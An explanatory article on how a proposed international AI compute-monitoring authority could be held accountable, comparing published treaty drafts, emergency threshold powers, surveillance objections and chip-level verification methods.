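# Accountability of an International AI Monitoring Authority

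## What would an international AI monitoring authority do, and who would it answer to?

An international AI monitoring authority is a proposed intergovernmental body that would check how states and companies use the computing power behind the most capable AI systems. No such body exists as of December 2026. Supporters want it to send inspectors, keep records and tell governments when somebody breaks the rules, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does for chemical weapons. Arms controllers call this work verification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025 that would make a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, responsible for verification.

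A body with such powers could also do harm. Its staff would know where the world's most valuable computers are and a good deal about what runs on them, and under the stronger proposals they could order a company to stop. A powerful government might use the authority to hold back a rival, or the industry it inspects might come to control it. The problem of accountability is how to prevent such abuses while leaving the authority strong enough to catch a state that cheats.

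### Why chips and data centres

Anyone who holds a finished AI model can copy it like any other large file, which makes models themselves hard to police. Training a new one is a far more conspicuous business. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, comes out of training runs in which thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months. Developers measure a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip, which drafters use as a unit of capacity (the "H100-equivalent"), performs at most about 10¹⁵ of these per second at the precision common in training, and a large cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that American rules have used as a threshold, therefore needs

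10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 30,000 H100s working for a little over three months and drawing, with their cooling, something like 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes.

Large AI data centres need substations and cooling plant that are visible in satellite images. A handful of firms design the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones, so an authority could also count chips as they leave the factory and track them to the data centre.

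Proposals give the authority some or all of five jobs. It would keep a register of large computing clusters, with their owners and locations. It would inspect them, either on routine visits or through challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites that another state suspects. It would approve or stop training runs above a training threshold, the amount of computation above which a developer must report a run or may not start it. It would change the technical rules, including the threshold, as training methods improve. It would also report breaches to member governments. Approving runs and changing thresholds go well beyond the ordinary work of the IAEA, which checks what states do with nuclear material, while national regulators license the reactors.

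In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper from a 2026 research sprint on arms control data, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari outline a mostly remote monitoring system. It would use data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with information that operators agree to provide. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and would also make visits when the data showed an anomaly or a state requested one. Critics fear that such a system would grow into general surveillance of computing.

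Computing power is also only a proxy for danger. Better training methods extract the same ability from fewer operations, so each year a fixed threshold misses more of the systems it was meant to catch. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same computing cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They add that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 largely still hold, whereas AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. The authority would have to keep revising its rules, which would give unelected officials a lot of discretion.

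### How treaty agencies work

Some treaties avoid the question of who a monitoring agency answers to by not creating one. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each team answered only to its own government.

Mutual inspection becomes unmanageable with many parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many parties used inspectors from an institution in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the two-party rate. A standing inspectorate would therefore be a normal choice for a large AI treaty, but not the only one. It is attractive because a neutral staff can coordinate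 hundreds of visits and produce findings that are harder to dismiss as political.

International inspectors belong to no single government, so another body has to supervise them. The IAEA and the OPCW arrange this in much the same way. A conference of all member states meets every year and approves the budget. Between conferences, a smaller governing council, with 35 states at the IAEA and 41 at the OPCW, supervises the agency and makes most of the political decisions. The permanent staff, including the inspectors, form the secretariat, which is led by a Director-General with a four-year term. At the IAEA, the council appoints the Director-General with the conference's approval. At the OPCW, the conference makes the appointment on the council's recommendation. The agencies' operations differ in size. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities,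 while the OPCW has around 100 inspectors.

IAEA inspectors establish the facts of a suspected breach and report them to the Director-General, who passes the matter to the council. The governments on the council decide whether the state has broken its obligations and, if it has, report the case to the UN Security Council. If an AI authority followed this pattern, its Director-General would see nearly all the evidence but answer to a council that had seen only a summary, and some of the council's members would be governments under inspection.

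*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI covering 49 proposals for new bodies, leaves open whether an international AI institution should decide by consensus or simple majority, and what rules should govern updates to its mandate. Consensus gives every member a veto, including any that have something to hide. Majority voting removes that veto, but states that expect to be outvoted then have a reason not to join.

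### Accountable to whom?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He was referring to the companies that build AI, but the remark also applies to a monitoring authority that could halt their work.

Scholars of public administration usually treat accountability as a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. All of these parts are necessary. An agency that publishes an annual report nobody can act on is transparent but not accountable. A government that forces out an agency head without hearing a defence has imposed a consequence without asking for an explanation, which is closer to intimidation than to accountability.

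An AI authority would have at least four audiences of this kind. Member states fund it and grant its powers, so they can question the Director-General, cut the budget or appoint somebody else. An inspected state is usually a member too, but during an inspection its concerns are narrower: that the visit is justified and that its military secrets stay secret. If it is dissatisfied, it can refuse the inspectors entry. The companies that own the chips have no seat in the conference, and neither do their employees or the people whose data they process. The public also has no seat, and cannot tell whether the authority is inspecting diligently unless it publishes its findings.

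These audiences want incompatible things. Suppose that a data centre in one country uses far more power than its declared work should need. Inspectors copy the cluster's logs and conclude that the operator, a private company, probably carried out a training run without reporting it. The governing council reasonably asks to see the logs before it accuses anyone, since it would otherwise have to take the secretariat's word. But the logs also contain details of how the company trains its models, and one of the governments on the council is home to the company's main competitor. If the Director-General hands over the logs, the members can check the finding, but the authority has failed to protect the company's secrets. If the Director-General provides only a summary, the secrets are safe, but the members have to vote without checking the evidence themselves.

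Companies and individuals have the least leverage of the four, largely because an international organisation has immunity from suits in national courts. The authority needs this protection because, without it, any government with compliant judges could obstruct its work with lawsuits or order it to hand over its files. But immunity also blocks valid complaints. A company that lost months of work to a mistaken stop order could not sue the authority unless the treaty provided another place to bring the claim.

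Another danger is capture, in which a public body is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to control, or of one powerful member. This can happen without bribery. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. An inspector who hopes to work for one of those companies next has a motive to be lenient with it. A state can get its way by supplying money or intelligence that the agency needs.

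Any check on the authority that can stop an abusive inspection can also stop a justified one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection. The OPCW's council then has twelve hours to cancel it, by a three-quarters vote of its members, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 of the 41 votes, so inspections are hard to block. Drafters of an AI treaty could make blocking easier, or could require majority approval before any inspector leaves. Either change would protect an innocent state from harassment, but it would protect a cheating state with enough allies equally well, because the council would not yet know whether the state was cheating when it voted.

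Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not use formal challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. They would let anomalies in the computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. This avoids the problem of great-power protection, but it also removes the point at which a government could object that the suspicion was groundless, and it shifts the power to start an inspection to whoever sets the trigger.

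### Where things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, governments have agreed on no body with the power to inspect AI data centres across borders. Calls for a dedicated agency have come mostly from people outside government. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, called for an international AI safety body in May 2023. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, repeated the call after the 2024 Seoul AI summit in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*. In September 2026, she and Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, for eight years, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that states have governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary from the National University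 of Singapore, asks for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, arguing that voluntary commitments by companies cannot replace public authority.

Serving leaders have been more careful. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signatures on behalf of the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories want companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Enabling verification could mean employing a corps of inspectors or only writing a testing manual, and the power to convene states is much weaker than the power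 to stop a training run.

The statement stayed open for signature, and four days later Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 countries. More importantly, neither the United States nor China took part, as The Hague Insider noted in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026), and most of the companies that an authority would want to inspect are based in those two countries. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Also in September, Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times described as mainly self-regulation in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).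 The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face did go to the Security Council and, according to Aguirre, asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's own project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its stated purpose is to widen access to AI, especially for developing countries. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments on whether they had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Chinese proposal got one point out of five. As of June 2026, it had a host city and a statement of aims, but nobody had specified who would pay for it or make its decisions.

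The UN already has two AI bodies, a scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence and a Global Dialogue in which every country has a voice, but neither has inspectors. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). States might begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But the immediate step he asked for was to begin discussions. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to hold governments to the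 deadline.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, proposes that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that AI should serve the public good. It also proposes that independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. These checks come nearest to verification, but they concern the safety of models rather than the whereabouts of chips, and the plan includes no international inspectorate. Checking the safety of models may be harder than tracking chips. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with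 no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

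## What checks do the published treaty drafts contain?

The only draft treaties for an AI monitoring authority come from researchers and campaigners. The most detailed is the MIRI draft, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as an example for negotiators to rework. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a facility open to inspection. Two of its fifteen articles deal with who controls the monitoring agency, the Coalition Technical Body. Article III sets up the institutions, and Article XIV covers changes to the rules.

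### Two governments in charge

Article III creates a governing council whose initial members are the United States and China. The council appoints the Director-General, adopts the budget, sets policy, approves challenge inspections and oversees the Technical Body. It needs consensus for all "proactive" decisions, a term the draft does not define. Any single member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. The council may invite other signatories to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they cannot vote. The coalition has no conference of all members like those of the IAEA and the OPCW.

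The council can recall the Director-General, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. Recall is presumably a proactive decision, which would require the United States and China to agree. Either government could still refuse a second term on its own, and either could veto the agency's decisions throughout the first. The draft lists no grounds for recall and has no rule for who takes over if the two governments cannot agree on a successor.

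Only council members pay for the regular budget, on a scale they set themselves. Smaller states therefore pay nothing, but they also lose the leverage that contributors have. Because the budget needs consensus, the United States or China could leave the agency without money by not agreeing to a figure. Article III has no rule for carrying over the previous year's budget.

Article XIV gives the council even more control over the treaty itself. The council sends proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree on it. Other states can suggest amendments through the Director-General, which the council must consider but need not adopt. All parties are also invited to a review conference every three years, but the conference has no stated decision-making power.

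Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The MIRI draft and the IAEA's statute both provide otherwise. The IAEA's statute allows amendments to bind members that opposed them, but only after two-thirds of the membership has accepted the change. Under the MIRI draft, if a hundred countries joined the coalition, two of them could rewrite the obligations of the other 98. This arrangement may be permanent, since MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. The drafters expect that other powerful states might join the council, but they set out no procedure for this, and each existing member could presumably block a newcomer.

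Articles III and XIV conflict over ordinary technical changes, such as a new definition of a covered cluster. Under Article III, the Technical Body "proposes" these changes, but under Article XIV it "may change" the rules itself, subject to a veto. A council member could therefore block a change by doing nothing under Article III, but would have to veto it under Article XIV. Both articles also omit the rules on restricted research from their lists of what the agency can ordinarily change, although Article VIII lets it change them and Article III lets it do so in an emergency.

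### A thirty-day rule change

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, acting alone, may immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that the treaty covers, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts for thirty days, after which it needs the council's approval. The draft sets no limit on how large the change can be, and it does not require the Director-General to consult anybody, give reasons or publish the evidence. It also does not specify who decides whether there is a security risk, though presumably the Director-General does.

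Suppose researchers publish a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the new method would bring about two years' progress at once. In the same estimate, the transformer architecture alone accounts for a factor of 7.2. A model that used to need 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the legal limit, would now fit just within it. The Director-General therefore lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP.

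Meanwhile, a company in Canada, which has signed the treaty but has no council seat, is ten days into a training run on 500 H100s. The run will use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth of what went into the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. American and Chinese inspectors approved it in writing beforehand, as the draft requires at this scale. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run will take

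5 × 10²³ ÷ (500 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. After ten days it has used 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so it is already over the new limit.

The treaty draft does not specify whether a new threshold applies to runs that have already started. If it does, Canada must halt the run and report it, and the company needs the Technical Body's approval to resume. Continuing without that approval would be dangerous, because the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without the Technical Body's explicit authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and it allows military force against such projects as a last resort. The company may not have that authorisation, because its written approval came from two governments' inspectors.

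Only the United States and China can overturn the Technical Body's emergency change to a limit, and it is unclear how soon. One clause gives each council member a veto over the Technical Body's decisions, which suggests that China could cancel a new limit on the first day. But under the emergency clause, such changes remain in effect for thirty days, and lawyers usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one, so a veto might have to wait. Scher and colleagues seem to intend an immediate veto, since they write in their notes that the agency's rapid decisions are subject to veto by any council member. MIRI also describes emergency changes as lasting "up to" thirty days, which is consistent with an early veto but doesn't confirm it.

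If the veto is immediate, the emergency power is of little use against the two countries that do most of the world's frontier training, because either can cancel a change that hurts its own companies. If the veto has to wait, nothing in Article III prevents the Director-General from letting the change expire and issuing it again on day 31. The council could recall the Director-General, but that probably takes both members, so a Director-General supported by one of them could keep the lower limit in force indefinitely over the other's objection. A rule against repeating an emergency measure without the council's approval would prevent this.

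On day thirty, the change needs the consent of both governments. If either refuses, the ban's limit returns to 10²⁴ FLOP, although the company apparently still needs the Technical Body's permission to restart. If both consent, the lower limit stays in force indefinitely.

Canada's own options are poor. The treaty's dispute procedure is fast, with an explanation due in five days, but it is designed for complaints about another party, and the Technical Body is not a party. Canada could still ask the council to look into the matter, but it would be appealing to the same two governments that will decide whether to keep the change. It could recommend an amendment, but only through the Director-General. The next review conference might be three years away. Withdrawal takes twelve months and would require Canada to give up its large AI clusters.

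The company has no formal rights. It can lobby the Canadian government or hope for a carve-out, an exemption that the Technical Body may grant to activities the Director-General considers safe. The draft contains no procedure for requesting a carve-out, and either council member could veto one. The company might seek compensation from Canada in a Canadian court, but the government would answer that the treaty left it no choice. At the draft's prices, the 500 chips are worth about $16 million. The company could still use them to run existing models while it waits.

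The change would also affect small users. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed to run unmonitored, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes cheating on such a cluster impractical. The same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. To restore the two-year margin, the Director-General would have to cut the permitted cluster to fewer than two chips, which the emergency power also allows. MIRI compares the 16-chip limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so a change aimed at one dangerous training method could bring inspectors into universities around the world.

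The agency can also stop training without needing the council's confirmation after thirty days. Under Article IV, the Technical Body may pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if its monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the Technical Body considers it safe to continue, though a council member can veto it. If a test result was worrying, a Director-General who doubted that the council would confirm the lower threshold could pause every run above 10²³ FLOP instead.

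### What the articles leave out

Only the United States and China hold binding checks under Articles III and XIV. Other states have one source of influence elsewhere in the treaty, since each party sends a representative to the Research Controls division, the part of the Technical Body that decides which AI research to restrict. But Scher and colleagues provide no voting rule for the division, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The Director-General can also create and disband the agency's divisions, apparently including this one.

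The agency has a Legal and Compliance division but no inspector general, meaning an investigator whom the head of the agency cannot dismiss or overrule. The articles do not provide for an outside auditor either. If a Director-General used an emergency order to favour a company or a government, the staff most likely to notice would be the Director-General's own subordinates.

The MIRI draft gives no role to an outside court, and the council makes the final decision in a dispute. Scher and colleagues took much of the draft's dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention lets states agree to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Under the draft, companies and individuals cannot appeal any decision, whether it concerns a training run, a chip shipment or a line of research.

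Some of these gaps are to be expected in a first sketch. Scher and colleagues leave many details to later annexes and invite governments to renegotiate the text. But they also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within twelve hours, so lack of space can't fully explain the gaps. They were much more worried about somebody evading the agency than about the agency misbehaving.

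The proposal responds to the objection that its plan would enable authoritarianism. It concedes that governments could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but argues that the present course is worse because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That is a reasonable argument for having a treaty, but it does not help in choosing between this treaty and one with more checks.

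### Other drafts

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains more checks than the MIRI draft. It has the same training ban and much of the same wording, but it spreads power far more widely. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every party has one vote. The conference would adopt the budget and elect ten members of a fifteen-seat council. The other five seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no veto on the council.

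The Canadian company would still have to stop on the first day, because this Director-General has the same emergency power. The difference comes at the end of the thirty days, when the council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes by simple majority. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could confirm the lower limit, even if the United States and China both opposed it. If Canada did not hold one of the elected seats, it could raise the matter in the conference, where all members have an equal vote. The company would have no more rights than before.

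Removing the Director-General takes two-thirds of the council. Amendments are harder because every party must accept them, and a single negative vote defeats one. This protects small states from new obligations they don't want, but it also lets any of them block a necessary reform. In both sets of notes, the drafters write that amendments "require substantial support from the parties". This is accurate for the version with a conference, but in the MIRI draft it is true only of the parties on the council.

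*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is much less detailed. It also bans systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it leaves the monitoring agency to later negotiations. Until those succeed, the parties would review the threshold once a year in Geneva, with no voting rule, and would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They could therefore take months to respond to a sudden drop in the computation needed for a dangerous model. Once the agency existed, it would adjust the thresholds itself, and it could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build advanced AI safely. Because it would also research how to control such systems, it would be judging its own work when it decided whether to lift the ban.

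| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Council of the United States and China, which may expand | Fifteen-member council and a conference of all parties | Yearly conference; agency left to later talks |
| Who can block a threshold change alone | Either council member | Nobody | Unclear, as there is no voting rule |
| Head of the agency | Four years, renewable once; the council can recall, probably by consensus | Same term; recall by two-thirds of the council | None specified |
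| Who pays | Council members | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Not specified |
| Amendments | Council consensus, binding on all parties | Acceptance by every party | No procedure |
| Appeal for companies | None | None, though states can appeal against slow approvals | None |

Some proposals would take the decision to stop training away from political councils. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold must accept audits of their models, security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group whose staff co-wrote the paper, also says in its announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, that the institutes would judge whether the risk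 is unacceptable. Technical staff would probably judge a new training method better than diplomats. But safety institutes are mostly government bodies, and a minister who can replace an institute's head has some influence over what it finds.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes dividing the work among several bodies. A council would make the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A separate adjudication mechanism would settle disputes, so that the council would not have to judge complaints about its own decisions. A joint laboratory would be the only place allowed to develop very high-risk AI. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue for constraints on AI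 developers that are open to independent audit.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. If its drafters copied the IAEA's structure as well as its purpose, the agency would have a conference of all members and a board where no state has a veto. This would make the agency much closer to the fifteen-member design than to MIRI's.

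### Speed and great-power consent

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for their small council. AI changes quickly, and they argue that the agreement can adapt fastest if few parties have to approve changes. They also think no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that neither would sign unless it kept control over how the rules affect its security.

Speed is a weak argument for a small council. In an emergency, the Director-General acts first and the council votes later, whatever its size. For other decisions, the voting rule matters more than the number of members. If each member independently has a 70% chance of approving a proposed change, two members who need consensus will approve it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Fifteen members will approve it 95% of the time by simple majority, but less than 1% of the time if they need consensus. Real governments do not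 vote independently, but the example shows why a small council looks efficient only if every member has a veto.

Deadlock also weakens the treaty. If the two members cannot agree on a new threshold, the old one stays in force while training methods improve. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, after two years of stalemate developers could train, within the legal limit, models that had previously needed nine times that much computation. The draft's restrictions on research might slow this improvement, but the agency would also need the council's cooperation to keep them up to date.

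The argument from consent is much stronger. Both countries stayed out of the September 2026 statement on frontier AI, which asked far less of them than any of these drafts. The Senate would probably never approve a fifteen-member council that could stop an American training run with six votes. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft acknowledges that states might not trust an international agency with so much authority, and suggests a narrow agreement between the two leading powers as an alternative.

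The United States and China already belong to the IAEA and the OPCW, and neither has a veto on the governing council of either body. This suggests that great powers will sometimes accept being outvoted. The evidence is only partial, because AI matters more to both economies than chemical weapons ever did, and the IAEA inspects states with recognised nuclear arsenals much more lightly than other states.

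The authority would need the consent of other states too. Scher and colleagues rely on the chip supply chain to make verification practical, and that chain runs through TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes all extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. If the Netherlands refused to sign, the treaty would have a serious gap. The drafters recognise that states with such leverage might join the council, but they offer no protection to countries without it.

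Consent must also last through changes of government. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and to build international institutions that survive geopolitical rivalry. The United States would have at least three presidents in that time. Under the MIRI draft, each of them could veto any agency decision and hold up the agency's budget.

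The need for US and Chinese consent is a stronger reason to give each country a veto over rule changes than to let the two amend the treaty for everyone else. Neither would be likely to let other countries impose new limits on its companies, and a veto protects it from that. Negotiators could keep both vetoes and also require a majority of all parties to approve each amendment. The two countries could still block any amendment, but they could no longer impose one on the other parties. Amendments would take longer, although urgent changes to the thresholds would still go through the Director-General.

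## Can AI computing be verified without general surveillance?

Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP must first show the Technical Body all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. Staff examine the material under supervision, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. But the Technical Body can also ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model), including the finished model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. At 2025 rental prices of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that run costs roughly $6,000 to $8,000, so the rule would cover many university projects as well as frontier developers.

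Article V requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be listed on a register with its location, serial numbers and network connections. Governments update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before any chip is moved. Broken chips count as working until they are destroyed under supervision. Smaller clusters stay outside the monitored facilities, but governments must make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales so that nobody secretly assembles a large cluster.

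The draft also provides for monitoring people. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and bars governments from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part. To check this, Article IX requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and the Technical Body could track where people with relevant experience work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field.

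The Technical Body passes everything it learns to the United States and China. The articles on monitoring require it to protect confidential information, but they set no deadline for deleting that information and do not prohibit a government from using it for other purposes.

### The overreach objection

Critics of verification schemes start from the fact that computers are general-purpose machines. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk mostly about copyright, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones, so attempts to enforce such a ban end with machines that spy on their owners. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, expected licensing and surveillance of AI models to backfire by concentrating power in the few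 organisations that could still build them.

An AI authority might begin by monitoring a few hundred data centres. If training methods improved, it could lower the size threshold to catch smaller clusters. If some of those clusters were built from chips bought one at a time, it could ask shops for sales records. If someone then published a method that works on a gaming computer, it could widen the list of forbidden research. Each step would close a real gap in enforcement, making it hard for later officials to argue for reversing it.

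Repressive governments would benefit most from the treaty. It would oblige them to track computer scientists and punish forbidden publications, and they could present the arrest of a troublesome programmer as compliance. They would also have good tools for exploiting the data collected. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI has reduced the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, and adds that authoritarian practices are not confined to authoritarian states.

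The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for accepting surveillance on this scale. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a world in which anybody could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Bostrom argued that a few people in any large population would use it, so such a world could survive only by catching nearly all of them beforehand. He sketched a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. He did not recommend building it now, and he acknowledged that such powers could entrench a tyranny.

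The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in 2008 that a world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely, because it would have no freer neighbours to compete with. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim replied to Bostrom that the growing complexity of technological systems might cause collapse without any single disastrous invention. Watching individuals would do little to prevent such a collapse. The most useful reply for AI is that Bostrom's argument for watching everybody depends on the dangerous thing being easy to make, while training a frontier model currently takes thousands of specialised chips. His argument would apply to AI only if training became cheap enough to do at home.

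MIRI answers that an unchecked race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. This is plausible, but the argument depends on the treaty working. Suppose the race has a 20% chance of ending in permanent rule by a few people, and the treaty has a 50% chance of preventing this. The treaty then reduces the risk by ten percentage points, so it makes tyranny less likely overall only if there is less than a 10% chance that governments use its powers to build a lasting tyranny of their own. Someone could agree with MIRI about superintelligence and still reject the treaty because they think that chance is higher.

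The two dangers are also connected. If the treaty collapsed, a government that had gathered its chips into a few known sites and kept a list of its best researchers would be well placed to build superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, but this shows only that such monitoring is feasible, which the critics never doubted. The safeguards matter more, because the less inspectors can see, the less a government could abuse.

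### Checking a declared data centre

When the owner of a data centre has declared it, inspectors only need to determine whether its chips carried out a training run above the limit. They need to know how many chips there are, how long they ran, and whether they were training a model or only running an existing one (inference), but they do not need to read anyone's chatbot conversations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a simple protection called managed access. A state under inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms, but it must then try to resolve the inspectors' suspicions another way. In a data centre, inspectors could count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and point cameras at the doors, with the screens turned off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*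 (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that such inspections could start immediately, and that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The MIRI draft would similarly allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. Inspectors could read the code, as the MIRI draft proposes. Keeping all the data on site would prevent them from copying it, but they could still remember a clever training method and describe it to a competitor later.

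A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work, namely inference and idling, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even though Kimpson disguised some of the training in five ways. In continuous monitoring it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

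The detector can miss hidden training if the recordings it learns from already contain some training. Kimpson found that mixing 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level could leave the detector unable to detect one kind of hidden training. It raised no alarm on permitted work either, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. False alarms could also be a problem in large clusters. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour, so they would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting.

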